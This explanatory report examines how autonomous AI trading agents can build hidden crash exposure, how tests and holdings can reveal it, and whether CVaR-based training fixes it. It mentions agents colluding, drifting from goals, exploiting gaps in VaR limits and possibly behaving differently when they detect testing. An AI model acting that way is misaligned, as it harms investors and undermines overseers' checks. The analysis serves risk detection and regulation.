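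By June, Breeden thought the use of agents in trading could grow quickly, although firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same events, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. The Bank of England is experimenting with simulated markets, together with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, to find out which design features lead agents to herd.

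Breeden raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This could prevent agents from selling into a falling market, but it would not remove their existing exposures. A fund that had sold puts would still owe the buyers money, and might be unable to hedge while trading was suspended.

In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the Bank of England concluded that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. It linked these developments mainly to cyber and operational risks, not to trading losses.

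The Financial Policy Committee still sees little use of agents in the most important financial functions, and only 2% of firms in an October survey reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But the Committee believes agents could cause harm even if each one works as intended. An agent can likewise create hidden tail risk by exploiting a gap in a VaR limit while doing what its developer trained it to do.

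### Why firms might be careful anyway

Hall emphasised in 2024 that he was describing future risks, not anything he saw in the market. He said trading firms were cautious about unpredictable systems because a badly behaved agent could lose them money and regulators would hold the trading manager responsible. He cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, which found that firms trading their own money used machine learning widely but mostly relied on simple statistical models instead of neural networks. He also understood that firms used deep learning to find trading signals, then traded on them with simpler, more predictable algorithms.

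This is a good argument where the firm would bear the crash loss and knows about the exposure, but it is weaker where clients bear most of the losses. Competition can also reduce caution, as Rajan argued about human managers, and Hall likewise expects investors to move money to whichever traders perform best.

Banks that lend to hedge funds also have an incentive to check the funds' risks and demand collateral. Flood and Monin cite a finding that more than 1,700 hedge funds, about 18% of the industry, closed in 2008, but that the losses fell mainly on the funds' investors rather than their main brokers. Lenders' caution may therefore have protected the banks but not the funds' clients. Such caution doesn't always protect the banks, however. In 2007 Erik Sirri, then a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Congress that when banks transfer risks to hedge funds and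 also lend to them, some of the risk can return to the banks in forms that are hard to measure.

### Can regulators use AI to close the gaps?

Breeden thinks AI should transform how central banks monitor risk. It could combine many kinds of data, possibly in a "digital twin" of the financial system that simulates how participants would react to each other. If an AI system had full details of a fund's positions, it could also estimate the fund's losses in thousands of scenarios, which would make it harder to hide a loss that occurs just outside the scenarios in a standard stress test. But no system could distinguish Flood and Monin's simulated funds using only their forms, which are identical, so regulators would first need more detailed data.

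AI supervision could also create new gaps. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022) points out that an AI system responsible for financial stability would need precise, fixed objectives. These would make it more predictable, and so easier to exploit, than human regulators, who can be deliberately vague about how they will respond. Some traders would exploit the system deliberately, and others by accident, using strategies that look harmless individually but cause damage when many people use them. Traders' reactions to the system would also change the patterns it had learned from past data.

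Existing rules share part of this weakness, since the fund in the earlier example did not need AI to get round a VaR limit. Regulators could make any system harder to exploit by varying its scenarios or keeping some secret. But they cannot conceal everything, because banks need to know roughly how much capital the rules will require.

Daníelsson and colleagues are more optimistic about using AI for routine supervision, such as detecting fraud or large daily losses on individual positions, where the rules are clear and there are many similar cases to learn from. Financial crises are rare, and each differs in important ways from earlier ones. The researchers worry that good results in routine work, along with savings on expensive staff, will persuade authorities to trust AI with preventing crises too. Switching the AI off would become harder over time, because people would no longer understand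 how it represented the financial system and could not predict what would happen without the AI.

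## Can hidden tail exposure be detected before a crash?

How much anyone can detect depends on what they can see. An outside investor often has only a fund's monthly returns, while an auditor or broker may also see its positions. The developer of an AI system can run a copy of it through hypothetical crashes, which nobody can do with a human manager.

### Separate betas for rises and falls

An ordinary regression gives a fund one beta, which hides any difference between good and bad months. Lo estimated two, using

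R = α + β⁺M⁺ + β⁻M⁻ + ε.

Here M⁺ is the market's return in months when it rises and zero otherwise, and M⁻ is its return in months when it falls and zero otherwise. A put seller should have a small β⁺ and a large β⁻. The first four rows below are Lo's estimates for hedge fund indices from January 1996 to November 1999. The last two come from running the same regression on the monthly returns he published for Capital Decimation Partners, his hypothetical put-selling fund.

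| | Beta in rising markets | Beta in falling markets |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging-market shares | 0.16 | 1.49 |
| Distressed companies | −0.11 | 0.58 |
| Merger arbitrage | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Option arbitrage | −0.78 | 0.33 |
| Capital Decimation Partners, 1992–1999 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| Capital Decimation Partners, 1992–1997 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The emerging-market index seemed almost unrelated to American shares when they rose, but its monthly return dropped by about 1.5 percentage points for every 1% they fell. The option arbitrage index tended to earn less the more the market rose, and perhaps also the more it fell, as a seller of both puts and calls would. However, its beta in falling markets could easily be due to chance.

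Over the full eight years, Capital Decimation Partners has an ordinary beta of 0.98, so it looks about as risky as the index. Separate betas for rises and falls show that it was three times as sensitive to falls. But an analyst who ran the same test at the end of 1997, with six years of data, would have found the fund slightly *less* sensitive to falls than to rises. The index had not lost more than 5.3% in any month by then, and the fund's puts had strikes about 7% below the market. The test can detect this exposure only after the index has fallen far enough for the puts to affect the fund's returns disproportionately.

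A regression on option returns can pick up the exposure somewhat earlier. The analyst adds the monthly return from buying an index put to the regression, and a negative coefficient means that the fund behaves like a put seller. A put's price reacts to moderate falls and to rising volatility, so the exposure can show up before the market reaches the strike. Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, used option-based strategies this way and found that many equity-focused hedge fund strategies had payoffs resembling a sold put on the market. However, if the analyst measures each put's return only at expiry and every put expires worthless, the buyer's return is −100% every month. The regression cannot distinguish this constant from α, so it counts the seller's premiums as skill.

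### The manipulation-proof measure

*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) gives an extreme example of the manipulation a better measure has to withstand. A manager sells one option that expires in a month and keeps all the fund's money in a risk-free asset. If the option expires worthless, the fund has a positive return with no variation, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite. Because this happens with some positive probability, the expected Sharpe ratio is infinite too.

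Goetzmann, Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, worked out what a measure must look like if a manager without information is to gain nothing by gaming it. Their measure is

Θ = 1/[(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{(1/T) Σ [(1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ)]^(1−ρ)},

where rₜ is the fund's return in period t, fₜ is the risk-free rate, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The constant ρ sets how heavily losses count, and researchers usually choose a value between 2 and 4. A risk-free investment that paid Θ a year more than the ordinary risk-free rate would get the same score as the fund.

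With ρ = 3, the formula averages one over the square of each period's growth factor, and a lower average gives a better score. Ignoring interest, a 10% gain adds 0.83 to the sum, a 50% loss adds 4, a 90% loss adds 100, and a total loss makes the sum infinite.

Several of the tricks described earlier don't work on this measure. It scores each period separately, so poor past results don't make a larger bet more attractive. A larger gain always raises the score, whereas it can lower the Sharpe ratio. Because losses count for more than gains of the same size, taking extra risk at a fair price lowers the expected score.

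Smoothing returns can still improve the score, although Rácz writes that reporting averaged returns cannot. With ρ = 3, a 20% loss followed by two flat months adds 3.56 to the sum in the formula. Three monthly losses of 7.2%, which compound to the same 20%, add 3.48, which gives a better score. An analyst should therefore unsmooth the returns of illiquid funds before applying the measure.

A larger weakness is that the measure reflects only losses already in the record. With ρ = 3 and a risk-free rate of 0.4% a month, Capital Decimation Partners, which sells puts, scores about 33% a year and the S&P 500 about 10%. The next table adds one month in which the index falls 20% and the fund loses everything.

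| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation-proof measure, actual record | 33% | 10% |
| The same with a crash month added | Minus infinity | 6% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio with a crash month added | 0.63 | 0.67 |

A fund that has just lost all its clients' money would still have a Sharpe ratio nearly as good as the index's. The manipulation-proof measure rates such a fund correctly, but by then it is too late to help the clients.

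The manipulation-proof performance measure also reacts weakly to milder signs of tail risk. In *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, Maillard (2017) generated returns with chosen levels of skewness and kurtosis to see how much each lowered the score. With ρ = 3 and volatility of 6% a month, a skewness of −1 raised the penalty for risk by about 3%, which adds only 0.2 points a year to the penalty of about 6.5 points for ordinary volatility. A strategy that earns a premium of a few points a year would easily make up for that. The penalty grows with volatility and with ρ, so it is smallest for funds with steady returns.

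### The doubt ratio

Brown and colleagues turned the measure into a warning sign called the doubt ratio. It estimates how strongly an investor would have to dislike risk to find the fund no better than Treasury bills, and is roughly

1 + 2x/s²,

where x is the average return above the risk-free rate and s² is the variance. A very high value means that the record looks too good for the risk it shows. According to Rácz, 34 of the 1,710 hedge funds that Brown and colleagues examined had ratios above 150, and other statistical tests for manipulation also flagged about 80% of those.

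The doubt ratio would flag the strategy described earlier that usually gains 1% a month and occasionally loses 49%. Over a record without a crash, that strategy's ratio is about 200. But Capital Decimation Partners' returns were volatile enough not to raise suspicion, so its ratio is only about 21, compared with 17 for the S&P 500.

Choosing funds by the usual measures makes the problem worse. González, Papageorgiou and Skinner (2016), in *Persistent Doubt*, found that investors who pick funds by Sharpe ratio also pick funds whose performance is persistently doubtful. When the researchers ranked funds by a version of the manipulation-proof measure instead, the top group's advantage was smaller and less persistent.

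### What a mimic can do

Refining these tests cannot fully solve the problem if the record contains no crash. Lo estimates that measuring the yearly probability of a rare disaster takes 475 years of data. Eight years without a crash are consistent, at the usual 5% significance level, with a crash probability of up to 31% a year.

*The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young's 2008 paper, proves something stronger. A manager with no skill can copy any series of returns above a benchmark, without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. If the target is to multiply the benchmark's return by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on, the copy succeeds with a probability of at least

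1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

The method is the imaginary manager Oz's trade. To earn an extra 10% in a year, the manager of a $100 fund sells 110 contracts at 9.09 cents each. Each contract pays the buyer $1 if a share index ends below a set level. The trade has at least a 38.6% chance (1.1⁻¹⁰) of succeeding ten years in a row. Until the fund collapses, its record is identical to that of a manager who really beats the benchmark by 10% a year.

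The proof assumes that index prices move continuously, as in the Black–Scholes model, and that the index has a higher expected return than the risk-free rate. The second assumption makes the true chance of a payout lower than the option's price implies. The proof also assumes that the manager can trade such options at their fair price and that investors see only returns. An agent that can only buy shares with its own cash could not carry out this strategy, so restricting what an agent can trade protects against it even though analysing returns does not.

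On a $100 million fund with a 2% management fee and a 20% performance fee, the mimic would expect to earn more than $40 million over ten years. Penalties don't help either, because any penalty that deters a risk-neutral mimic also deters a skilled manager. If a manager must put up a deposit D, which is forfeited if the fund fails, and promises total growth of G above the benchmark, a skilled manager could instead invest D privately and gain D(G − 1). The skilled manager will therefore take part only if the fee exceeds that amount. A mimic collects the fee with probability 1/G and loses D otherwise, so the mimic expects to profit under the same condition.

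### A test that allows for unseen losses

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) presents a significance test designed with this mimic in mind. The test subtracts the risk-free rate and the return due to market exposure from each period's return, then compounds what is left. If the manager has no skill, the expected final value of $1 is at most $1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. To show skill at the 5% level, a fund therefore has to grow twentyfold after these adjustments.

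The threshold of twentyfold growth is strict because a mimic can reach it with a probability of exactly 5%, so a weaker threshold would not be safe. Foster and colleagues give the example of an invented fund called Piggyback, which holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months through an option position that could bankrupt it. An ordinary t-test gives Piggyback a p-value below 0.00001, which would suggest overwhelming evidence of skill, while the new test gives 0.14. For Capital Decimation Partners, the t-statistic is about 4.8, but the compounded value is only about 8, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.13 under the new test.

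Piggyback's regular 2% jumps would look odd to anyone who plotted them. A manager could hide them by adding about 0.33% a month with some random variation, which would make the returns look normally distributed. Such a fund would last about 25 years on average, with an apparent alpha of 4% a year.

The test must use the fund's final value, not its highest. Foster and colleagues describe a fund that held the American market at double exposure from 1926 to mid-1968, then bet against it with the same leverage until 2010. Its beta over the whole period was zero, but by 1968 it had grown 226-fold without any skill.

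This protection also makes the test hard for honest managers to pass. A fund that beat its benchmark by exactly 10% every year would need 32 years to pass. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, passes with a p-value of 0.013 on data from 1976 to 2010. A more powerful version of the test, which applies leverage to the record, gives 0.00095, but if Berkshire was the best of 500 shares, the corrected figure is 0.475. *A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* describes a related test and reports that little power is lost when the required level of significance is high. Even so, a new AI fund with three years of results has no realistic chance of passing, whether or not it has skill.

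### When the holdings look harmless

A list of positions would have immediately revealed the risk in Capital Decimation Partners, because it would have shown the put options the fund had sold. Lo invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, to show that a list of positions does not always reveal the risk. This fund holds 500 stocks and some debt, but no options. Lo published its weekly position in one of the stocks.

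| Week | Share price | Shares held | Value of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | 7,057 | $282,281 |
| 2 | $40.25 | 5,850 | $235,456 |
| 3 | $36.50 | 33,013 | $1,204,981 |
| 7 | $39.88 | 5,843 | $232,970 |
| 25 | $40.13 | 2,140 | $85,870 |

The fund's trades reproduce a sold two-year put on 10 million shares with a strike of $25. They look like an ordinary bet that prices will recover, because the fund buys when the price falls and sells when it rises. A put seller's exposure grows as the price falls towards the strike, so the fund must keep buying to match it. If the price fell far below $25, the fund would hold close to 10 million shares, more than 1,400 times its first holding.

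The first week's list doesn't show this, because the risk lies in the rule for changing the holdings. A series of lists shows more. Between weeks 2 and 3, the price fell 9% and the holding grew to 5.6 times its size, mostly with borrowed money. An auditor could compare the holdings with those needed to reproduce a sold put, much as François and colleagues compared their agents' positions with a delta hedge. But the auditor would have to guess the strike and expiry for 500 shares, and a rule that starts buying only after a 15% fall wouldn't show up in the holdings until that fall happened.

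The two funds would also lose very different amounts in a sudden crash. If the price suddenly dropped from $40 to $20, a real put seller would owe at least $50 million. The second fund would lose only about $141,000 on its 7,057 shares, because it would not have had time to buy more. If the price instead slid steadily to $20, the second fund would lose roughly as much as the put seller.

### Running the system through a crash

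A developer can test an agent's trading rule directly. The developer first freezes the agent's current positions, including any options, and revalues them after a large simulated fall. This reveals exposures like those of Lo's first fund. Exposures like those of the second fund show up only if the developer lets a copy of the agent trade through the fall.

Suppose three agents each have $100 and hold one share worth $100. The *holder* never trades. Each time the price falls by $1, the *dip buyer* increases its holding by 10%, borrowing as needed, and the *dip seller* cuts its holding by 10%. Both reverse these trades as the price recovers.

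| Scenario | Holder | Dip buyer | Dip seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide to $80 and full recovery | $0 | +$5.70 | −$0.90 |
| Sudden drop to $80 | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 |
| Steady slide to $80 | −$20 | −$57.30 | −$8.80 |

The agents start with identical holdings and lose the same amount in a sudden drop, so only the slide distinguishes them. The first row shows why training might favour the dip buyer, which profits from every fall that reverses. If every fall in the training data reversed, the dip buyer would have the best record of the three.

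The developer should record holdings, debt and required collateral at each step as well as final losses, which don't show how close the dip buyer came to ruin. At $80 the dip buyer has 6.7 shares worth $538 but only $43 of its own money, and a further fall of 8% would wipe that out. The developer should keep the simulation running after a sudden drop, because the agent's next trades may be more dangerous than its first loss.

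Comparing an agent's losses in a smaller and a larger price fall is a useful check that requires no understanding of the neural network. If the agent loses much more than twice as much when the fall is twice as large, its exposure is growing as prices fall. The dip buyer loses $15.90 in a $10 fall and 3.6 times as much in a $20 fall, while the holder's loss doubles. Lo asked for conditional figures of this kind in 2001. He wrote that a VaR of $10 million may be less informative to an investor than knowing that VaR is $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5% or more, and $1 million otherwise.

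The developer can also search for the smallest fall that would ruin the account. This doesn't require choosing one scenario in advance or knowing how likely the fall is.

Buehler and colleagues' deep hedging experiment, described earlier, shows that running an agent in an altered simulated market can expose a weakness. But none of the experiments described so far tested whether a trained agent's simulated losses predicted its losses in a real crash.

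### How crash scenarios can mislead

A network trained on daily moves of up to 4% will still produce an order when the price falls 20%, but nothing in its training shaped that order. It might buy as much as it can or sell everything, depending on details such as how the developer scales the inputs. One easy check is to train several copies from different random seeds. If they trade alike on historical data but differently in a simulated 20% fall, the training data did not determine how the agent behaves there, and a good result from one copy means little. Another check is to increase the size of the simulated fall gradually and look for the point where behaviour changes abruptly.

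Scenarios can also be inconsistent. If the developer lowers share prices but leaves volatility, interest rates and option prices at their calm levels, the agent is tested in a market that could not exist. Replaying a real crash such as October 1987 avoids this, but a language model may recognise the crash and trade on what happened next. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, as Breeden has warned.

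The most common error is probably assuming that the agent can always trade at the simulated price. The dip seller's small loss depends on finding a buyer at every step down. If nobody buys until the price reaches $80, the dip seller loses $20 like the others. A fair test therefore repeats each scenario with higher trading costs, with rising margin requirements and with trading suspended.

### Choosing a method

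A firm that controls the system should first revalue its positions and run crash scenarios, because both can be done before a crash. Outside investors usually can't do either, and should treat a clean result from the return-based tests as weak evidence unless the record includes a severe fall.

| Method | Data needed | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate betas for rises and falls | Returns that include a sharp fall | Losses that speed up in falling markets | Exposure beyond the largest fall on record |
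| Regression on option returns | Returns and option prices | Payoffs like those of a sold put | Risks unlike the chosen options |
| Manipulation-proof measure | Returns | Gaming through leverage or changing stakes | Crashes that have not happened, smoothing |
| Doubt ratio | Returns | Implausibly steady records | Put sellers with volatile returns |
| Compound test for alpha | Decades of returns | Apparent skill that one crash could erase | Most real skill |
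| One list of holdings | Positions on one date | Sold options and current debt | Rules that build up exposure later |
| Repeated lists of holdings | Positions and prices over time | Buying that speeds up as prices fall | Rules that no price move has triggered yet |
| Crash scenarios | A copy of the system and a simulator | Behaviour in crashes missing from the data | Effects that the simulator leaves out |

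## Do tail-aware rewards and constraints solve the problem?

Tail-aware training can reduce crash losses if the training data contain similar losses. It does not penalise an agent for exposure to crashes that are missing from the data, so it leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. Hard limits and compulsory insurance depend less on the data, but they usually reduce returns and rely on other assumptions.

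### Turning CVaR into a training objective

Most tail-aware rewards use CVaR, the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. Calculating it from that definition means first finding the threshold where the worst cases begin, and this threshold moves whenever the strategy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this. For the worst 5% of cases, their formula is

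CVaR = minimum over v of {v + (1/0.05) × average of max(L − v, 0)},

where L is the loss and v can be any number. The v that gives the minimum is the VaR.

This example uses the strategy with a 98% chance of gaining 1% each month and a 2% chance of losing 49%, leaving out the noise. With v = 10%, the expression equals 10 + 20 × 0.02 × 39, or 25.6%. With v = −1%, it equals −1 + 20 × 0.02 × 50, or 19%, and no other v gives a lower figure. The strategy's CVaR is therefore a loss of 19%, while its VaR is a *gain* of 1%.

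The formula made CVaR practical because an optimiser can adjust the portfolio and v together, using only random samples of losses. For a simple portfolio of assets, the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve reliably. Training a neural network has no such guarantee, but the training algorithm can still work with an average over samples.

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) applied this idea to RL. The developer runs the agent through N episodes, ranks them by total return R, and finds the return q that marks off the worst share a. The algorithm then changes the network's weights in the direction

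(1/aN) × Σ (R − q) × Σ ∇ log π(action | situation).

The first sum covers only the worst episodes, and the second covers every action in an episode. π is the probability that the agent assigns to an action, and ∇ is the direction in the network's weights that would raise that probability. Since R − q is negative in the worst episodes, the update makes the actions taken in them less likely.

Another approach is to learn the whole distribution of returns. In *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) train a network to predict the quantiles of a hedger's final profit or loss. If the network predicts 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the average of the lowest five estimates the 95% CVaR. A bank can switch to a different tail share without retraining this network. In their experiments, policy search came within 2% of the best results they could calculate by dynamic programming.

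### Penalties and constraints

A penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of CVaR from the reward. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the penalty in every period, so it penalises each period's risk separately rather than the CVaR of the final loss. A constraint sets a maximum CVaR and lets the agent earn as much as it can within that limit. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, showed how to include several such limits, each for a different share of the worst outcomes.

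In RL, a developer can enforce a constraint with a multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. The algorithm raises the weight when measured CVaR is above the limit and lowers it when CVaR is below the limit.

Suppose each unit of a position earns 1 point and adds 4 points to CVaR. With a penalty weight of 0.2, each unit adds 0.2 to the reward, so the agent should buy as many as it can, but with a weight of 0.3, each unit subtracts 0.2, so it should buy none. A CVaR limit of 8 points would cap the position at two units. A constraint makes the position size easier to control, but both methods depend on the same measured CVaR.

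### Few tail observations and slow learning

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the basic policy-gradient method discards 95% of episodes when the tail is 5%. Cherrat and colleagues' formula for how much sampling is needed gives a factor of 20 for a 5% tail and 100 for a 1% tail, compared with 1 for an ordinary average.

The method also discards good episodes, so an agent that finds a better strategy early in training may learn nothing from it. If the worst episodes all have the same return, R − q is zero for each of them and learning stops. This could happen in a trading simulator if many early episodes end with an empty account.

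*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) shows the problem in a maze where the shortest route crosses a square with a highly random reward. With batches of 20 episodes and a 10% tail, only two episodes determined each update. The basic method failed to learn a reasonable route. Adding a second learning signal, which uses all the episodes to estimate quantiles, led the agent quickly to the longer, safer route.

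Mead and colleagues instead keep every episode but count any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that the best strategy stays the same if the cap equals that strategy's VaR, which the algorithm has to estimate as it learns. Unlike the clipping in Saidd's currency-trading agent, the cap leaves losses intact. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes two other remedies. One starts with the average return and gradually narrows the focus to the tail, and the other samples risky scenarios more often.

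### Plans that become inconsistent over time

An agent that minimises CVaR may choose a plan that it would later want to abandon. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) gives an example with a 10% tail. The best initial plan includes a gamble with an overall 1% chance of losing 2 points. The next-worst outcomes are gains of 1 point, so the worst 10% of cases average a gain of 0.7, compared with zero for the closest alternative. But if the agent reaches the point where it has to take the gamble, the loss of 2 makes up the entire worst 10% of the remaining outcomes. The agent would then prefer the safe action that it rejected when it made the plan.

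One solution is to hold the agent to its original plan by including its profit so far in its observations. The agent's final reward is then minus the amount by which its return falls short of a fixed threshold. But if heavy losses leave the agent far below the threshold, it has no reason to avoid a fair bet that cannot bring it back above it, because the bet does not change its expected reward.

The other solution is to apply CVaR again at every step, which keeps plans consistent but can greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose daily returns are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a daily CVaR of 2%. Over 20 days, the step-by-step measure adds up to 40%, while the CVaR of the total return is about 9%.

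### An options market maker trained on CVaR

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test on real prices in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*. Their agent manages the risk of a trading desk that takes the other side of clients' option trades. Each episode lasts 40 trading days and starts with three S&P 500 options, two sold and one bought. More client options arrive at random, more often after large market moves.

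Every day, the agent sees the index level and the options' combined delta, which is their sensitivity to small moves in the index. It then chooses what share of that delta to hedge by trading the index, which costs 0.03% per trade. The share can range from −0.2 to 2, and a share of 1 is ordinary delta hedging.

Chen and colleagues trained the agent for 60,000 episodes on data from 1996 to 2017. Two networks each predict 99 quantiles of the future profit or loss, and the algorithm takes the lower of the two predictions for each quantile as a precaution. It then adjusts the agent to improve the worst 5% of predicted outcomes. The table shows the average results of five training runs, tested on data from January 2018 to August 2023.

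| Market during the episode | Average loss in worst 5%, delta hedging | Average loss in worst 5%, agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | 201.9 | 184.0 | −8.9% |
| Calm and falling | 67.6 | 64.6 | −4.4% |
| Calm and rising | 50.9 | 54.7 | +7.4% |
| Volatile and rising | 122.5 | 134.6 | +9.9% |
| All episodes | 80.2 | 77.7 | −3.1% |

The agent reduced tail losses by favouring positions that gain when the index falls, the opposite of selling crash insurance. It did this mainly by hedging less than fully when the clients' options already gave the desk such a position. This reduced average profit by 0.65 per episode and CVaR by 2.5 points.

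Simple rules achieved part of this at less cost to profit. Chen and colleagues tuned six such rules on the training period, and the best one cut CVaR by 1.3 points while raising average profit by 0.41. It aimed to hedge 95% of the delta and traded only when the position had drifted too far from that target.

All five training runs beat delta hedging, but on the same five and a half years of market history. When the researchers resampled that history in blocks of 63 trading days, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in CVaR ran from −2.1 to +8.1 points, so the true effect could be zero. The study also can't show whether a CVaR objective would stop an agent from selling options for a premium, because the agent couldn't sell them.

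Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, gives another reason for caution. He trained agents to hedge a purchased call option by shorting the index, with a reward that penalised only daily losses. In nine yearly tests from 2015 to 2023, the agents shorted less on average than a standard delta hedge. This usually worked because volatility tends to rise when the index falls, which supports the price of the call. In 2022 volatility gave little support, and the agents did significantly worse on the reward they were trained to increase. Their CVaR was better than the delta hedge's in every year, but the difference was significant at the 5% level in only one.

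### Hedging and risk control without CVaR

Some systems described as hedging or risk-controlled use objectives that don't target tail risk. In *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning*, Lucius, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to trade an S&P 500 fund alongside an existing holding of shares. They rewarded it for profit after costs and kept the version with the best Sharpe ratio in 2018 and 2019. From 2020 to 2023, that version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50, with a confidence interval that overlapped the fund's. In 2022 the agent lost 0.57% while the shares lost 18.29%, so it offset none of the fall.

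*PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) combines a learned policy with a fixed rule that cuts holdings when prices have been falling or the VIX is unusually high. The rule determines 60% of the position, and the reward penalises drawdowns more heavily when the VIX is higher. Between 2020 and 2022, the system returned 27.6% on an S&P 500 fund with a maximum drawdown of 18.5%, compared with 17.6% and 34.1% for holding the fund.

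Duong and Huynh do not report results for the rule alone, so the learned part may have contributed little. The system held an average of 88% in shares when the VIX was low, which would leave it badly exposed to a crash that began in a calm market.

Their comparison with a fixed drawdown penalty is hard to interpret. An agent with this penalty had a maximum drawdown of 9.5% in the main run, but the average over five random seeds, including the one used in the main run, was 35.5%. The reported standard deviation across the five seeds is 3.2 points, which is impossible if one of them produced the 9.5% drawdown.

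### When the training data contain no crash

Chen and colleagues also trained their agent in simulated markets, with the same CVaR objective, and tested it on the same real data. In a simulator with constant volatility and no crashes, the agent learned roughly ordinary delta hedging, and its tail losses were 1.0% larger than those of the standard hedge. Training in a simulator with changing volatility reduced tail losses by 1.1%, compared with 3.3% for three runs trained on real history. The tail-aware objective therefore had little benefit without realistic tail events in training.

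The effect can be far larger for a strategy that sells crash insurance. The next table shows the earlier strategy that usually gains 1% but occasionally loses 49%, with noise of 1% a month added.

| | Record without a crash | True distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 95% CVaR | 1.1% | 20.4% |
| 99% CVaR | 1.7% | 49.8% |
| Largest position under a 95% CVaR limit of 5%, as a multiple of capital | 4.7 | 0.25 |
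| Loss in a crash at that position, as a share of capital | 231% | 12% |

An agent trained on the record without a crash would comply with the limit and still lose more than twice its capital. Using the 99% CVaR barely helps, because it is only 1.7% for that record. If a three-year record contained one crash, the estimated 95% CVaR would jump to about 28%, so the estimate depends mostly on whether the record happens to include a crash.

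### Added crashes and worst-case training

The obvious fix is to add crashes to the training data. If a developer makes 1% of months crash months, half the true rate, the strategy's measured 95% CVaR rises from 1.1% to 10.7%. The 5% CVaR limit then restricts the position to 47% of capital, and a crash loses 23% of capital instead of all of it. Even a rough guess at the probability is much better than leaving the crash out. But without the limit, an agent rewarded for profit would still take the position, because the position would seem to earn 0.5% a month on average.

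This method assumes the developer can imagine the right kind of crash. An agent that learns to avoid losses in a repeat of October 1987 may still have a large exposure to a currency crash or a wave of loan defaults. How much return the agent gives up depends on the probability the developer assigns to the crash. If that probability is too high, the agent will turn down insurance business that would have paid well for the risk.

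Worst-case training goes further and pits the agent against an adversary that changes the simulated market to worsen its results. CVaR is a mild version of this, because the 95% CVaR equals the worst average loss an adversary could cause by raising the probability of any outcome up to twentyfold. But raising probabilities this way cannot produce a crash that has zero probability in the simulation, so the adversary must also be able to create new crashes.

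The developer then has to decide how much power to give the adversary. In the three-state market described earlier, a crash contract sells for 6 cents and has a true expected payout of 2 cents. If the adversary can raise the crash probability to 5%, the agent still expects to earn 1 cent per contract and should sell. If the adversary can raise it to 7%, the agent should stop selling, which gives up an average profit of 4 cents per contract. Mead and colleagues note that the caution an agent learns through adversarial training is hard to quantify.

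### Leverage limits, loss floors and compulsory insurance

Setting a leverage limit doesn't require an estimate of how likely a crash is. An agent that can invest only its own capital in the strategy from the table loses about half of that capital in a crash but survives. The limit's cost is easy to calculate, because halving the position halves the average profit above the risk-free rate.

The limit works only if it measures exposure correctly. The first puts sold by Lo's hypothetical fund were worth about a tenth of its capital, but the fund would have owed more than eight times its capital on them if the index had fallen to zero. A limit on the options' market value would easily have allowed the trade, while a limit on the maximum loss would have blocked it.

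A loss floor reduces risk as the account approaches a set minimum. Duong and Huynh tested a common version, which invests three times the gap between the account's value and the floor. If the account has $100 and the floor is $80, the rule holds $60 in shares. If shares then fall 10%, the account drops to $94 and the rule cuts the holding to $42. They also tested a rule that holds less in shares when recent volatility has been high.

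| S&P 500 fund, 2020–2022 | Total return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 17.6% | 34.1% |
| Volatility rule | 8.0% | 28.9% |
| Loss floor at 80% of starting value | −2.8% | 21.7% |

The floor reduced the return over three years by about 20 percentage points, probably because the rule sold during the fall of early 2020 and held few shares in the recovery. The floor also protects only the starting capital. On a Nasdaq-100 fund, the same rule had a maximum drawdown of 36.1%, slightly worse than buy and hold, because the account had risen well above the floor before it fell. The rule assumes that the agent can trade before prices move too far. With a multiple of three, a sudden fall of more than a third would take the account below the floor.

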